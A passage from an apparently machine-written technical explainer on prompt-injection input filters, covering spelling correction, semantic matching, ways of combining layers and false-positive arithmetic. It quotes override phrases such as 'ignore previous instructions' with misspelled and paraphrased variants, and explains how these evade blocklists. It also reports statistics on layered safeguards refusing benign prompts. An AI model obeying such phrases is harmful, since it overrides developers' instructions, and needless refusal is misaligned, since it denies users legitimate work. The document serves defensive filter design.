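# Spelling correction and semantic matching as input filters for language models, and the false positives each layer adds

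## How the two layers work and how their errors are counted

An input filter is a program that decides, before a language model receives a text, whether to allow the text, block it or refer it to a person or a second model. Developers put these filters in front of chatbots and similar applications because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's message and any retrieved documents as one stretch of text, with no firm boundary between instructions and other content. A user, or anyone who writes a web page that the application retrieves, can therefore write something that the model follows as though it came from the developer. This is called prompt injection. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, ranked it first among the risks of language-model applications in August 2026, for the third year in a row, according to Infosecurity Magazine's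 *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

Some input filters work in two layers. The first corrects spelling, and the second compares the input's meaning with that of known attacks. OWASP's *Input threats*, a guide to attacks on AI systems, recommends combining such techniques but warns that detection remains difficult, with a substantial risk of missing attacks and of blocking legitimate requests.

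### Why a list of phrases fails

The simplest filter is a list of suspicious phrases. OWASP's *LLM Prompt Injection Prevention*, a short guide for developers, gives sample patterns, including one that matches "ignore previous instructions" with or without the word "all". Such lists are still used because they take very little computation. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) searched more than 1.2 billion web pages for 3,963 phrases because machine-learning detection would have taken too much computation at that scale.

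An attacker can get past a blocklist by changing the spelling. People easily read "ignroe" as "ignore", and a language model can often do the same, but a filter that searches for the exact word will miss it. This is a form of obfuscation, which means changing how a text is written so that a filter fails to recognise it but the meaning survives. OWASP lists deliberate misspellings, odd capitals and encoded text among the common forms.

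The attacker can also keep the spelling correct and change the wording. "Set aside what you were told earlier" means the same as the listed phrase "ignore previous instructions" but shares none of its words. In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) name paraphrase and synonyms as easy ways past a keyword filter. They also list false positives among its weaknesses. A student who asks what "ignore previous instructions" means would be flagged because the question contains the listed phrase.

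Spelling correction addresses the first weakness and semantic matching the second.

### The front end: normalisation and spelling correction

The front end is whatever runs before the deciding step. Two quite different operations go by similar names here.

Normalisation is rule-based clean-up of characters. OWASP recommends that software first apply NFKC, a standard Unicode procedure that replaces variant forms of a character with the ordinary one, and remove invisible characters. The next step is to convert capitals to small letters, preferably by a method that ignores the computer's language setting. On a machine set to Turkish, ordinary lower-casing turns the first letter of "IGNORE" into a dotless ı, so a search for "ignore" fails. NFKC leaves look-alike letters such as the Cyrillic а unchanged, so they need a further step. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard character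 set, publishes a table that assigns each character a prototype. Replacing every character with its prototype yields a "skeleton", and two strings count as confusable if and only if their skeletons are identical.

Spelling correction replaces a word that seems misspelled with the word the writer probably meant. A dictionary-based corrector looks for listed words that differ from the input by a few letters, while a neural corrector predicts the intended word from its context. Both methods produce a guess. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) gives "nite" as an example of "nice" with one letter replaced, but the intended word could also be "night" or "bite". Some spelling differences need no correction, such as "labor" and "labour", which are standard in different countries.

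Normalisation leaves "ignroe" unchanged because every letter in it is an ordinary Latin letter. Descriptions of filters often mention obfuscation but list only character-level operations. The front end in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) folds Unicode variants, collapses spaces and decodes encoded segments. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) describe a longer list for their own filter, CASCADE. It also turns digits used as letters back into letters and compresses repeated characters. Neither description includes a dictionary or a neural corrector. OWASP warns of spelling mistakes, but its recommendations don't include spelling correction either.

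A partial alternative to spelling correction is fuzzy matching, which accepts a word if it is close enough to a listed one. The sample code in OWASP's *LLM Prompt Injection Prevention* does this for a few single words, such as "ignore", "reveal" and "delete", and so catches scrambled versions of them without rewriting the input. But people often use those words for harmless purposes, so a rule that fires on one of them alone is more likely to flag harmless text than a rule that requires a whole phrase.

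Terminology also differs between fields. Sperduti and Moreo use "text normalisation" to mean turning slang and other unconventional forms into standard language, which is much broader than cleaning characters. They call any method that corrects text before performing the main task "double-step", so a filter that corrects its input first is a double-step method.

### Semantic matching: similarity, reference set and threshold

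The second layer works on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and a neural network produces it in such a way that texts of similar meaning get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, each of $n$ numbers, is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v})=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i^2}}$$

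The cosine ranges from −1 to 1. If each text had only two numbers, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) would give 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, because they point in nearly the same direction, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would give 0. Doubling every number in a list leaves the cosine unchanged, because it depends only on direction. Real embeddings are much longer, and the model in CASCADE produces 384 numbers per text.

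To turn similarity into a decision, the developer stores the embeddings of example texts, the reference set $R$. For a new input $x$ with embedding $e(x)$, a simple matcher finds the closest stored example and compares the result with a threshold $\tau$:

$$s(x)=\max_{r\in R}\cos\big(e(x),e(r)\big),\qquad \text{flag } x \text{ if } s(x)\ge\tau$$

*Defending Against Prompt Injections*, a tutorial for LMQL, a programming language that controls language models, builds a semantic matcher in a few lines of code. Its reference set has five sentences, each an attempt to obtain a secret, and the program flags any input whose similarity score against one of them is above 0.7. CASCADE uses 565 reference texts, 176 of which its developers labelled benign. If an input looks harmless and also resembles the benign examples, the program caps its score slightly below the threshold for review. Other semantic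 matchers use the output of a classifier trained on the embeddings as the score.

The LMQL tutorial uses a threshold of 0.7, chosen by judgement as low enough to allow some variation in wording. A more disciplined method is to score a pool of legitimate texts and set the threshold so that a chosen share of them, say 1%, would be flagged. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) does this with 10,000 benign requests, so that each filter under test starts from the same false positive rate. The 1% rate holds only for texts like those in the pool. If the pool contains cooking questions but the users are security engineers who discuss prompt injection, the real rate could be far higher, because a text about an attack tends to resemble the attack.

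### Two inputs, step by step

Suppose the reference set and the phrase list both contain "ignore previous instructions", and the threshold is 0.7. An attacker types the phrase with three misspellings. Another user asks about a medicine and makes one typo. The similarity scores in this example are hypothetical.

| Stage | Misspelled attack | Legitimate question |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Ignroe previuos instructons | My doctor changed the dose, so can I ignore previous instuctions on the label? |
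| After normalisation | Small letters; misspellings remain | Small letters; typo remains |
| Phrase match without correction | No | No |
| Similarity without correction | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| After spelling correction | ignore previous instructions | my doctor changed the dose, so can i ignore previous instructions on the label? |
| Phrase match after correction | Yes | Yes |
| Similarity after correction | 1.00 | 0.62 |
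| Semantic decision at 0.7 | Flag | Allow |

Without correction, the filter misses the attack. A threshold low enough to catch it would also catch the legitimate question, which has a higher score. Correction turns the attack into an exact copy of a stored example, so its similarity score rises to 1, far above the question's score.

Spelling correction can also cause false positives. The typo kept a patient's reasonable question from matching the phrase list, but once the corrector fixes the typo, a list that runs on the corrected text blocks the question. Correction also raises the question's semantic matching score from 0.58 to 0.62. The semantic matcher still lets the question through at a threshold of 0.7, but at 0.6 the correction would cause a block. How such errors accumulate depends on the rule that combines the layers, such as whether one flag is enough to block.

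### Correcting a copy or correcting the model's input

In the example, what happens to the corrected text afterwards matters a great deal to the user but does not affect the filter.

One option is to correct a copy of the input, use it for the decision and discard it, so that the model receives the original. Web application firewalls have long worked this way. LevelBlue's *Advanced Topic of the Week* explains that ModSecurity, a widely used firewall, copies the incoming data, transforms the copy and runs its rules on that, and never modifies the input. The Unicode Consortium likewise says skeletons are for comparison, not display. The digit 1 and the small letter l share a prototype, so the skeleton of an ordinary price or date containing a 1 is no longer correct text.

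The other option is to pass the altered text to the model. If the correction is wrong, the model answers a question the user did not ask. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a Persian word that means "a letter" with a certain invisible character and "names" without it, so a front end that strips invisible characters changes the word's meaning. Similarly, if a programmer asks why a misspelled variable name causes an error, a spelling corrector could fix the name before the model receives the code. False-positive rates do not include these errors, because the filter flagged nothing.

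Some systems rewrite only what they have flagged. The chatbot framework described above can replace the suspicious segment with a neutral placeholder and let the rest through. The LMQL tutorial replaces the whole message with a standard instruction, which has the same effect for the user as blocking it. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) trains a language model to repeat its input without any injected instructions. After deleting an injection, early versions sometimes invented a continuation instead of copying the remaining harmless text, so the developers added training examples to discourage this.

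Checking a copy is safer for legitimate users, but the model then receives a different text from the one the filter checked. LevelBlue describes a case in which a clean-up step deleted the attack from the copy, so the rule found nothing and the application received the attack in full. ModSecurity has a setting that runs the rule again after each transformation. This takes more time and raises the chance of false positives, so the standard rule set uses it only in a mode for administrators who accept both. CASCADE's rule engine similarly runs every pattern on the original input and on three altered versions. This guards against a bad transformation but gives each legitimate text four chances to match by accident.

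### Counting the errors

Suppose a filter receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks, with these results:

| | Flagged | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate inputs | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that the filter flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs that it flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, here 90 of 288, or about 31%. The base rate is the share of all inputs that are attacks, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%.

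More than two thirds of the flags in the table are false alarms, even with a false-positive rate of 2%, because the base rate of attacks is low. If the same filter received 5,000 attacks and 5,000 legitimate inputs, it would flag 4,500 attacks (90%) and 100 legitimate inputs (2%), and its precision would be almost 98%. Many test collections have roughly that balance, but the traffic of an ordinary chatbot presumably does not, so a precision figure means little unless the base rate is also given.

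Some filters, such as CASCADE, can send an input for review instead of allowing or blocking it. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş point out that an evaluator must then decide whether a referral counts as a flag. Suppose the filter in the table blocks 60 of the 90 attacks it flags and refers the other 30, and blocks 48 of the 198 legitimate inputs it flags and refers the other 150. If referrals count, the detection rate is 90% and the false-positive rate is 2%. If only blocks count, the rates are 60% and about 0.5%. Both pairs are accurate, but combining the first detection rate with the second false-positive rate would give 90% at about 0.5%, which the filter does not achieve under either convention.

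## What probability theory predicts when the layers are combined

The detection and false-positive rates of a filter that uses two layers depend on each layer's own rates, the rule that combines the layers, and how often both layers flag the same inputs.

### Four ways to combine the layers

Let $c(x)$ be the corrected version of an input $x$, with similarity score $s$ and threshold $\tau$ as before. The simplest arrangement matches only the corrected text:

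$$\text{flag } x \text{ if } s(c(x))\ge\tau$$

Correction can move a score across the threshold in either direction. Suppose the matcher catches 60 of 100 attacks in their original spelling. If correction lifts 25 of the missed attacks above the threshold and drops 5 of the caught ones below it, the filter catches 60 + 25 − 5 = 80. If the matcher flagged 100 of 10,000 legitimate inputs before correction, and correction adds 40 flags and removes 10, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 1.3%. We cannot predict from theory whether the gains will exceed the losses.

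A filter can avoid the lost detections by checking both versions and flagging the input if either one matches:

$$\text{flag } x \text{ if } \max\{s(x),\,s(c(x))\}\ge\tau$$

In the example, this catches 85 attacks, because the 5 that correction would have lost still match in their original form. It also keeps the 10 false alarms that correction would have removed, so the false-positive rate is 1.4%.

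A stricter filter flags an input only if both versions match:

$$\text{flag } x \text{ if } \min\{s(x),\,s(c(x))\}\ge\tau$$

This catches 55 attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.9%. A developer can apply the same "either" and "both" rules to two kinds of check, such as a phrase list and a semantic matcher.

The remaining arrangement is routing, in which one layer decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to the next. It needs a lower threshold $\tau_1$ and an upper threshold $\tau_2$:

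$$\text{flag } x \text{ if } s(x)\ge\tau_2,\ \text{ or if } \tau_1\le s(x)<\tau_2 \text{ and the next layer flags } x$$

If a share $h$ of attacks reaches the upper threshold, a share $m$ falls between the thresholds, and the next layer flags a share $q$ of the attacks in between, the detection rate is $h+mq$. It cannot exceed $h+m$, because the next layer does not receive attacks that score below the lower threshold $\tau_1$. The same formula gives the false-positive rate when $h$, $m$ and $q$ are shares of legitimate inputs instead of attacks.

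### What the separate rates determine

Take any group of inputs, and suppose layer A flags a share $a$ of them and layer B a share $b$. If the two layers flag a share $o$ in common, then

$$\text{either}=a+b-o,\qquad \text{both}=o$$

The subtraction is there because $a+b$ counts the common inputs twice. The overlap cannot be larger than the smaller of the two shares, and it cannot be so small that the total exceeds the whole group. Therefore

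$$\max(a,b)\ \le\ \text{either}\ \le\ \min(1,\,a+b)$$

$$\max(0,\,a+b-1)\ \le\ \text{both}\ \le\ \min(a,b)$$

These bounds apply separately to attacks, where they limit the detection rate, and to legitimate inputs, where they limit the false-positive rate. The layers may overlap more on one group than on the other. An "either" filter performs worst when its two layers catch the same attacks but raise false alarms on different legitimate texts.

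*WAInjectBench* (2025) tested prompt-injection detectors for AI agents that browse the web. Combining five detectors, so that a text was flagged if any one of them flagged it, gave a false-positive rate of 1.70%, almost exactly the sum of the five separate rates. The combination's detection rate was 30.8%, little more than the best single detector's 27.7%, and that detector had a false-positive rate of 0.11%.

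The upper bound also helps developers choose thresholds. A developer who can accept at most 1% false positives could set the thresholds so that one layer has a false positive rate of 0.4% and the other 0.6%. An "either" filter then stays within 1% however much the layers' false positives overlap, provided both rates hold for real users' texts.

### A worked example with rare attacks

Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs are attacks. Layer A detects 60% of attacks with a 1% false positive rate, and layer B detects 80% with a 2% rate. The table shows the result if the layers are independent, then the range the bounds allow without that assumption.

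| Rule | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision | Possible range of attacks caught | Possible range of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 60 | 999 | 5.7% | – | – |
| B alone | 80 | 1,998 | 3.8% | – | – |
| Either | 92 | 2,977 | 3.0% | 80–100 | 1,998–2,997 |
| Both | 48 | 20 | 71% | 40–60 | 0–999 |

Independence means that a flag from A doesn't change the probability of a flag from B, both among attacks and among legitimate inputs. The overlap is then the product of the two rates. The share of attacks that get past both layers is 0.4 × 0.2 = 8%, so the "either" rule catches 92%. Of the 99,900 legitimate inputs, 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02%, or about 20, are flagged by both layers.

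Adding A to B under the "either" rule catches 12 more attacks and produces 979 more false alarms. An input that only A flags has about a 1 in 83 chance of being an attack. Whether A is worth adding depends on how much harm a missed attack does and what happens to a flagged user.

The low precision follows from Bayes' theorem. With base rate $\pi$, detection rate $d$ and false-positive rate $f$,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f},\qquad \frac{\text{true alarms}}{\text{false alarms}}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{d}{f}$$

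At a base rate of 0.1%, the first factor on the right is 1/999, so $d/f$ must reach 999 for half of the alarms to be real. The ratio is 60 for layer A, 40 for layer B and about 31 for "either". For "both" it is 60 × 40 = 2,400, because the ratios of independent layers multiply when an alarm requires both.

In 2000, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* made this argument about programs that watch computer networks for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small installation that logs a million records a day, about 20 of which are affected by two intrusions. That is a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If its detection rate fell to 70%, the share of real alarms would fall only to 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rose to 1 in 1,000,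 the share would be around 2% even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, not missed intrusions, limit such a system, because the people who receive them soon stop believing the alarms.

His base rate was an assumption, and chatbot operators seldom know the real one either. The calculation still shows how much precision depends on it. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a comparison of prompt-injection detectors, one detector's precision falls from 89% when one input in ten is an attack to 43% at one in 100 and 7% at one in 1,000. According to *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a filter with 90% detection and 0.1% false positives would reach 47.4% precision at one in 1,000. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that precision depended as much on how difficult the harmless examples were as on how rare the attacks were.

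### Why independence rarely holds

Two layers can work in quite different ways and still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others for almost any filter. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, express this as

$$P(\text{A and B both miss})=Q_A Q_B+\operatorname{cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

Here $\theta_A(x)$ is the probability that A misses a particular attack $x$, and $Q_A$ is its average over all attacks. The covariance is positive if A and B tend to miss the same attacks. Under the formula, the layers can decide independently on each attack, and the dependence between their misses comes entirely from the mix of easy and hard attacks.

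Suppose half the attacks in the worked example are easy and half are hard. A misses 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, while B misses none of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. The average miss rates are still 40% for A and 20% for B, but both layers now miss 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 14% of all attacks instead of 8%, so "either" catches 86 attacks instead of 92.

Legitimate inputs vary in the same way. Suppose 5% of them discuss computer security, and all the false alarms come from this group. A flags 20% of the group and B flags 40%, which gives the original overall rates of 1% and 2%. Both layers flag the same 8% of the group, about 400 inputs, so the "both" rule produces 400 false alarms instead of the 20 expected under independence. Even though it now catches 54 attacks, its precision falls from 71% to about 12%. The "either" rule produces about 2,600 false alarms, down from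 2,977.

The high precision of "both" is therefore the least reliable figure in the example. Even a small overlap among false positives sharply reduces it, and a test on a few hundred legitimate texts could easily miss that overlap.

Measurements suggest that such overlap is normal. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites an experiment with seven defences against attempts to make a model break its rules, in which all fifteen measurable pairs had positive correlations, from 0.30 to 0.75. In the example above, the correlation for attacks is about 0.31. Engineers who write several versions of a program so that one can cover for another have had the same problem. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of that work by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, calls the assumption of independent failures untenable, but finds clear evidence that diverse versions improve reliability somewhat.

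If a filter flags an input when either the original or the corrected text matches, checking the corrected text can add false positives only among inputs that the corrector alters, because the two checks return the same answer on the rest. Suppose the matcher flags 1% of legitimate inputs in their original form, the corrector alters 20% of legitimate inputs, and the matcher flags 2% of those after correction. The combined false positive rate is then at most 1% + 0.2 × 2% = 1.4%. The added risk is greatest for people whose ordinary writing the corrector often changes.

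Some published guarantees depend on independence. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a detector that takes a vote among the internal layers of a language model. Its upper bound on the false-positive rate shrinks exponentially as voters are added, but the derivation assumes "approximate independence" between non-adjacent layers. If each voter flags 10% of legitimate inputs and half the votes suffice to flag a text, the bound is about 4% for ten voters and 0.2% for twenty. Without independence, the rate could be as high as 20%. Each voter could still flag only 10% of legitimate inputs if one input in five drew exactly half the votes and the rest drew none. The bound is correct under its assumption, but it cannot replace a count of false positives from the complete vote.

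The bounds hold only if each layer behaves in the stack as it does alone. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested seven defences separately and found that 60% of benign prompts were refused by at least one of them, below the 81% that independence predicts. The combined stack, however, refused 83%. Some of the defences changed the text or the model's behaviour, which affected the other defences. A spelling corrector that passes its output to the next layer is also designed to change the text that layer receives.

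### Comparing a stack with a single layer

An "either" filter usually catches more attacks than its best layer but also flags more legitimate text, and lowering a single layer's threshold could have both effects too. In the worked example, "either" detects 92% of attacks with 2.98% false positives if the layers are independent, while B alone detects 80% with 2%. A fair comparison lowers B's threshold until B also has 2.98% false positives. If B then catches 85% of attacks, adding layer A contributes 7 percentage points, not 12. If B catches 93%, the developer would do better without layer A.

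Moving a detector's threshold can greatly change the share of attacks it catches. *PromptShield* (2025) reports that PromptGuard, a small detector from Meta, caught 22.8% of attacks at a false positive rate of 2.9%, and 12.8% at a rate of 1.0%. Someone who compared a stack of filters at the 2.9% rate with PromptGuard alone at the 1.0% rate would credit the extra layers with a gain that changing the threshold could also have produced.

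*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compares detectors at a fixed false-positive rate of 1%, but with thresholds chosen on the same benign texts used for the test. According to the paper, this favours the detectors, since an operator has to choose the threshold before the real inputs arrive. A stack with several adjustable thresholds can be tuned to the test texts in more ways, so it needs a separate set of benign texts even more than a single layer does.

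An extra layer is useful only if it beats flagging more inputs at random. Layer B alone could reach 2.98% false positives by also flagging a random 1% of everything it would otherwise allow, which would raise its detection rate from 80% to 80.2%. Barreno, Cárdenas and Tygar prove in *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers* that when layers are independent, flagging an input if either layer flags it, or only if both do, always beats such random mixtures. The proof assumes each layer has a fixed threshold, so it does not show that a stack beats a single layer with an adjustable threshold.

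Without independence, a combination of layers can fail to meet even the minimum standard. In an example from Barreno and colleagues, one classifier flags 70% of attacks and 20% of legitimate inputs, while another, barely better than chance, flags 42.5% and 40%. Both classifiers flag 32.5% of attacks and 10% of legitimate inputs. Applying only the better classifier to a random half of the inputs would catch 35% of attacks with the same 10% false-positive rate. Adding a weak layer can therefore make a filter worse even when that layer's detection rate is higher than its false-positive rate.

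### Routing and the base rate

Routing sends fewer inputs to a slow or expensive layer and changes the mix of inputs it receives. Suppose the first layer in the worked example flags 40 attacks and 100 legitimate inputs outright, routes 40 attacks and 1,960 legitimate inputs to the next layer, and allows the rest. Attacks make up 2% of the routed inputs, twenty times their share of all inputs. If the next layer detects 75% of the routed attacks with 5% false positives, the whole filter catches 70 attacks and raises 198 false alarms. Its precision is 26%, but the first layer has allowed 20 attacks through without a second check.

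The next layer can only correct the errors that reach it. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) uses this to derive a bound for filters that block every unresolved case. Let $L$ be the number of legitimate inputs that a routed layer receives and can release. The layer can add at most $L$ correct decisions compared with blocking everything routed to it. In one gateway the paper examines, the layer received 7,453 inputs but could release only 152, all of them attacks, so even a perfect classifier in that position would have added no correct decisions.

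Routing works best if the layers make different mistakes. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026), whose method chooses detectors separately for each input, reports that some detectors missed attacks in long structured texts, while another raised false alarms on large groups of harmless texts. A router can use such differences, but it must identify them before the correct verdict is known.

### Do the two layers cover each other's weaknesses?

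The reason to combine spelling correction with semantic matching is that each handles a different way of disguising an attack. Littlewood and Strigini recommend assessing defences by type of attack, since an average hides whether one layer is strong where the other is weak. The table divides attacks by whether the attacker has changed the spelling, the wording or both. The phrase list runs on the corrected text and the semantic matcher on the original. All the miss rates are hypothetical.

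| | Wording of a known attack | Wording changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Spelling unchanged** | Both layers catch the attack. List misses 0%, matcher 0%. | The matcher recognises the meaning. List misses 100%, matcher 20%. |
| **Spelling changed** | Correction restores the listed phrase. List misses 10%, matcher 60%. | Correction restores no listed phrase, and misspellings disturb the matcher. List misses 100%, matcher 80%. |

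If attackers spread their attempts equally over the first three cells and never changed both spelling and wording, the list would miss 36.7% of attempts and the matcher 26.7%. If those misses were independent, 9.8% of attempts would get past both layers. The actual figure, assuming independence only within each cell, is 8.7%, so the layers complement each other. When all four cells are equally common, the actual figure is 26.5%, higher than the 21% expected under independence, because both layers are weak against attempts that change both spelling and wording. An attacker who finds this bottom-right cell can use it every time, and 80% of those attempts would get past both layers.

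Running the matcher on corrected text might repair this cell, but only if the corrector picks the right words. In the misspelled paraphrase "Set aisde what you were told earlier", swapping two letters of "aisde" gives "aside", and replacing one letter gives "aisle". If the corrector chooses "aisle", the matcher receives a correctly spelled sentence with the wrong meaning and no sign that a word was guessed. A corrector that uses context would probably choose "aside" here, but when several words are misspelled, the context is damaged too.

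Suppose the matcher catches 80% of these attacks after a successful correction and 10% after a wrong one, compared with 20% when no correction takes place. If correction succeeds for a share $r$ of them, the detection rate is

$$0.8\,r+0.1\,(1-r)$$

The detection rate exceeds 20% when $r$ is above one in seven. Suppose an attack has five misspelled words that matter, and the corrector gets each right 90% of the time independently. Then $r=0.9^5$, or 59%, and the detection rate is about 51%. With five such words, the corrector breaks even at about 68% accuracy per word. On these numbers, even a mediocre corrector helps in the weakest cell, though the cell remains much weaker than the others. The calculation covers only attacks. The corrector also rewrites legitimate inputs, and the false alarms this causes must be counted separately.

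### Why correction cannot add information

The corrected text depends only on the original, so it cannot contain any information about the writer's intention that the original lacks. Suppose $g$ is the best possible classifier for corrected text. A classifier that receives the original text could apply the same correction, then apply $g$, and get identical results. The best classifier for original text is therefore at least as good as the best one for corrected text. This is a version of the data processing inequality from information theory.

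Correction can also destroy useful evidence. For example, 20 inputs might all become "ignore previous instructions" after correction, when eight were attacks with deliberate misspellings and twelve were correctly spelled questions from a language class. A classifier given the original texts could separate the two groups by their spelling. Given only the corrected text, it must treat all 20 alike, making 8 errors if it allows them or 12 if it blocks them. Any method that merges different spellings for stability loses some information about the original text in this way.

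Real matchers are far from ideal, and this is why correction can help them. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, analyse a simple classifier that learns the average of each of two classes from $N$ examples per class and assigns a new item to the nearer average. Each item is a list of $n$ numbers, and $S$ measures how well separated the classes are. The error rate is approximately

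$$Q\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{S}}{\sqrt{1+\left(\frac{n}{2S}+1\right)\frac{1}{N}+\frac{n}{4S}\cdot\frac{1}{N^2}}}\right)$$

where $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. They then shorten each list by a method that preserves the difference between the classes and discards some of the irrelevant variation. With $S=4$ and ten examples per class, shortening the lists from 1,000 numbers to 100 cuts the error from about 30% to about 10%. With unlimited examples the error is 2.3% either way, and the advantage disappears.

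A spelling corrector is not guaranteed to preserve the difference between attacks and legitimate inputs. Its benefit is closer to another case that Turgeman and Tirer mention, in which an already trained classifier receives inputs that differ from its training data. Processing that makes those inputs more like the training data should then improve the results. This applies to a semantic matcher if its embedding model learned mainly from text with ordinary spelling and its reference set contains few misspelled attacks. Training the matcher on misspelled text would address the same problem directly, and the better the matcher handled misspellings, the less a corrector could add.

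## Experiments on spelling correction placed before a classifier

Most experiments on correcting text before classification use film reviews, abusive comments or spam instead of prompt injections. They still show how much accuracy a corrector can restore after someone misspells words on purpose, and how it changes ordinary text.

### Edit distance and the noisy channel

The edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-letter changes that turns one into the other. The Levenshtein version counts insertions, deletions and replacements, and the Damerau-Levenshtein version also counts a swap of two neighbouring letters as one change. To compare strings $a$ and $b$, a program works out $D(i,j)$, the distance between the first $i$ letters of $a$ and the first $j$ letters of $b$, starting from $D(i,0)=i$ and $D(0,j)=j$:

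$$D(i,j)=\min\begin{cases}D(i-1,j)+1\\ D(i,j-1)+1\\ D(i-1,j-1)+[a_i\ne b_j]\\ D(i-2,j-2)+1 & \text{if } a_i=b_{j-1} \text{ and } a_{i-1}=b_j\end{cases}$$

The term $[a_i\ne b_j]$ is 1 if the letters differ and 0 if they match. The last line covers swaps of adjacent letters, so "ignroe" is one edit from "ignore" instead of two.

A simple corrector leaves dictionary words alone and replaces any other word with the nearest dictionary word. Often several words are equally near. *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation* (Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues, 2022) lists 26 dictionary words one letter away from "like", including "bike", "lime" and "live".

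The noisy-channel rule breaks such ties with probabilities. It treats the typed word $x$ as a distorted version of an intended word $w$ and chooses

$$\hat{w}=\arg\max_w P(w)\,P(x\mid w)$$

Here $P(w)$ is how common the word is, and $P(x\mid w)$ is how often someone who means $w$ types $x$. This is Bayes' theorem again, and a low base rate counts against a rare word as it does against a rare attack. Suppose someone types "pervious", which describes ground or concrete that lets water through. If one word in 10,000 is "previous" and one attempt in 500 to type it comes out as "pervious", the product is 2 in 10 million. If "pervious" itself is one word in 10 million and people nearly always type it correctly, its product is about 1 in 10 million. The rule therefore changes "pervious" to "previous", even in an engineer's question about pervious concrete.

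A corrector that never changes dictionary words avoids this mistake if its dictionary contains "pervious". But it also misses any misspelling that forms a real word.

### Choosing a word by its context

The neighbouring word "concrete" would help a corrector choose between "pervious" and "previous". *Context-Sensitive Malicious Spelling Error Correction* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses word embeddings to make this kind of choice. It uses the embeddings only to pick a replacement word, and a separate classifier labels the corrected text.

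Their program first checks each word against a vocabulary, which for most of their tests contains the words that occur more than 100 times in English Wikipedia. For a word outside the vocabulary, it collects all the listed words at the smallest edit distance. "Stupd", for example, is one edit from both "stupid" and "stud". The program then measures how well each candidate $c$, with embedding $v_c$, fits the words up to $p$ places away on either side, whose embeddings are $v_i$:

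$$\operatorname{dist}_p(c)=\min_{a_i}\frac{1}{\lVert v_c\rVert}\Big\lVert\sum_i a_i v_i-v_c\Big\rVert^2$$

The weights $a_i$ can take any value, so the distance is zero if some mixture of the neighbours reproduces the candidate exactly. Suppose there is one neighbour, with the embedding (1, 0), and the candidates are (4, 3) and (3, 4). The best mixture matches the first number of each candidate but not the second, which gives distances of 9/5 = 1.8 and 16/5 = 3.2. The program therefore ranks (4, 3) higher. It repeats this for $p$ from 1 to 4 and adds the results with weights of $1/p$, so the closest neighbours count most.

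The researchers misspelled the most toxic word in each of 2,380 comments, and this method found the right word in 84.0% of cases, compared with 71.3% for the best of three existing tools. On spam emails, the figures were 78.6% and 63.9%. If errors are independent, a method with 84.0% accuracy would correct all five important misspellings in a text only 42% of the time.

The gains were much smaller on misspellings that people had made themselves. Gong and colleagues took 571 tweets with spelling errors and classified them as racist, sexist or neither. Correction raised the detection rate for racist tweets from 61.7% to 68.1% and precision from 63.0% to 64.0%. For sexist tweets, both figures fell by about one percentage point. The Google spell checker raised the detection rate for racist tweets to 70.2% but lowered precision to 56.9%. The paper does not report false-positive rates.

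Some of the errors came from abbreviations. In a tweet about "nsw promo girls", the corrector changed "nsw" to "new". The team had added frequent slang from the training tweets, such as "tmr" for "tomorrow", to the vocabulary, but this doesn't protect abbreviations that are rare in those tweets.

### A neural corrector in front of BERT

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, trained a neural network to predict the intended words from a whole misspelled sentence. They started from an existing design, the semi-character network, which represents each word by three lists: one for the first letter, one for the last letter, and one that counts the letters in between without recording their order. With 66 possible characters, this gives 198 numbers per word. Swapping inner letters doesn't change these numbers, so "ignore" and "ignroe"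 have identical representations.

A recurrent layer then processes the sentence in both directions and combines each word's numbers with information from its neighbours. The network picks the most probable word from a vocabulary of 10,000. To train it, the researchers swapped, dropped, added or replaced inner letters of words in film reviews, and used the original words as the correct answers.

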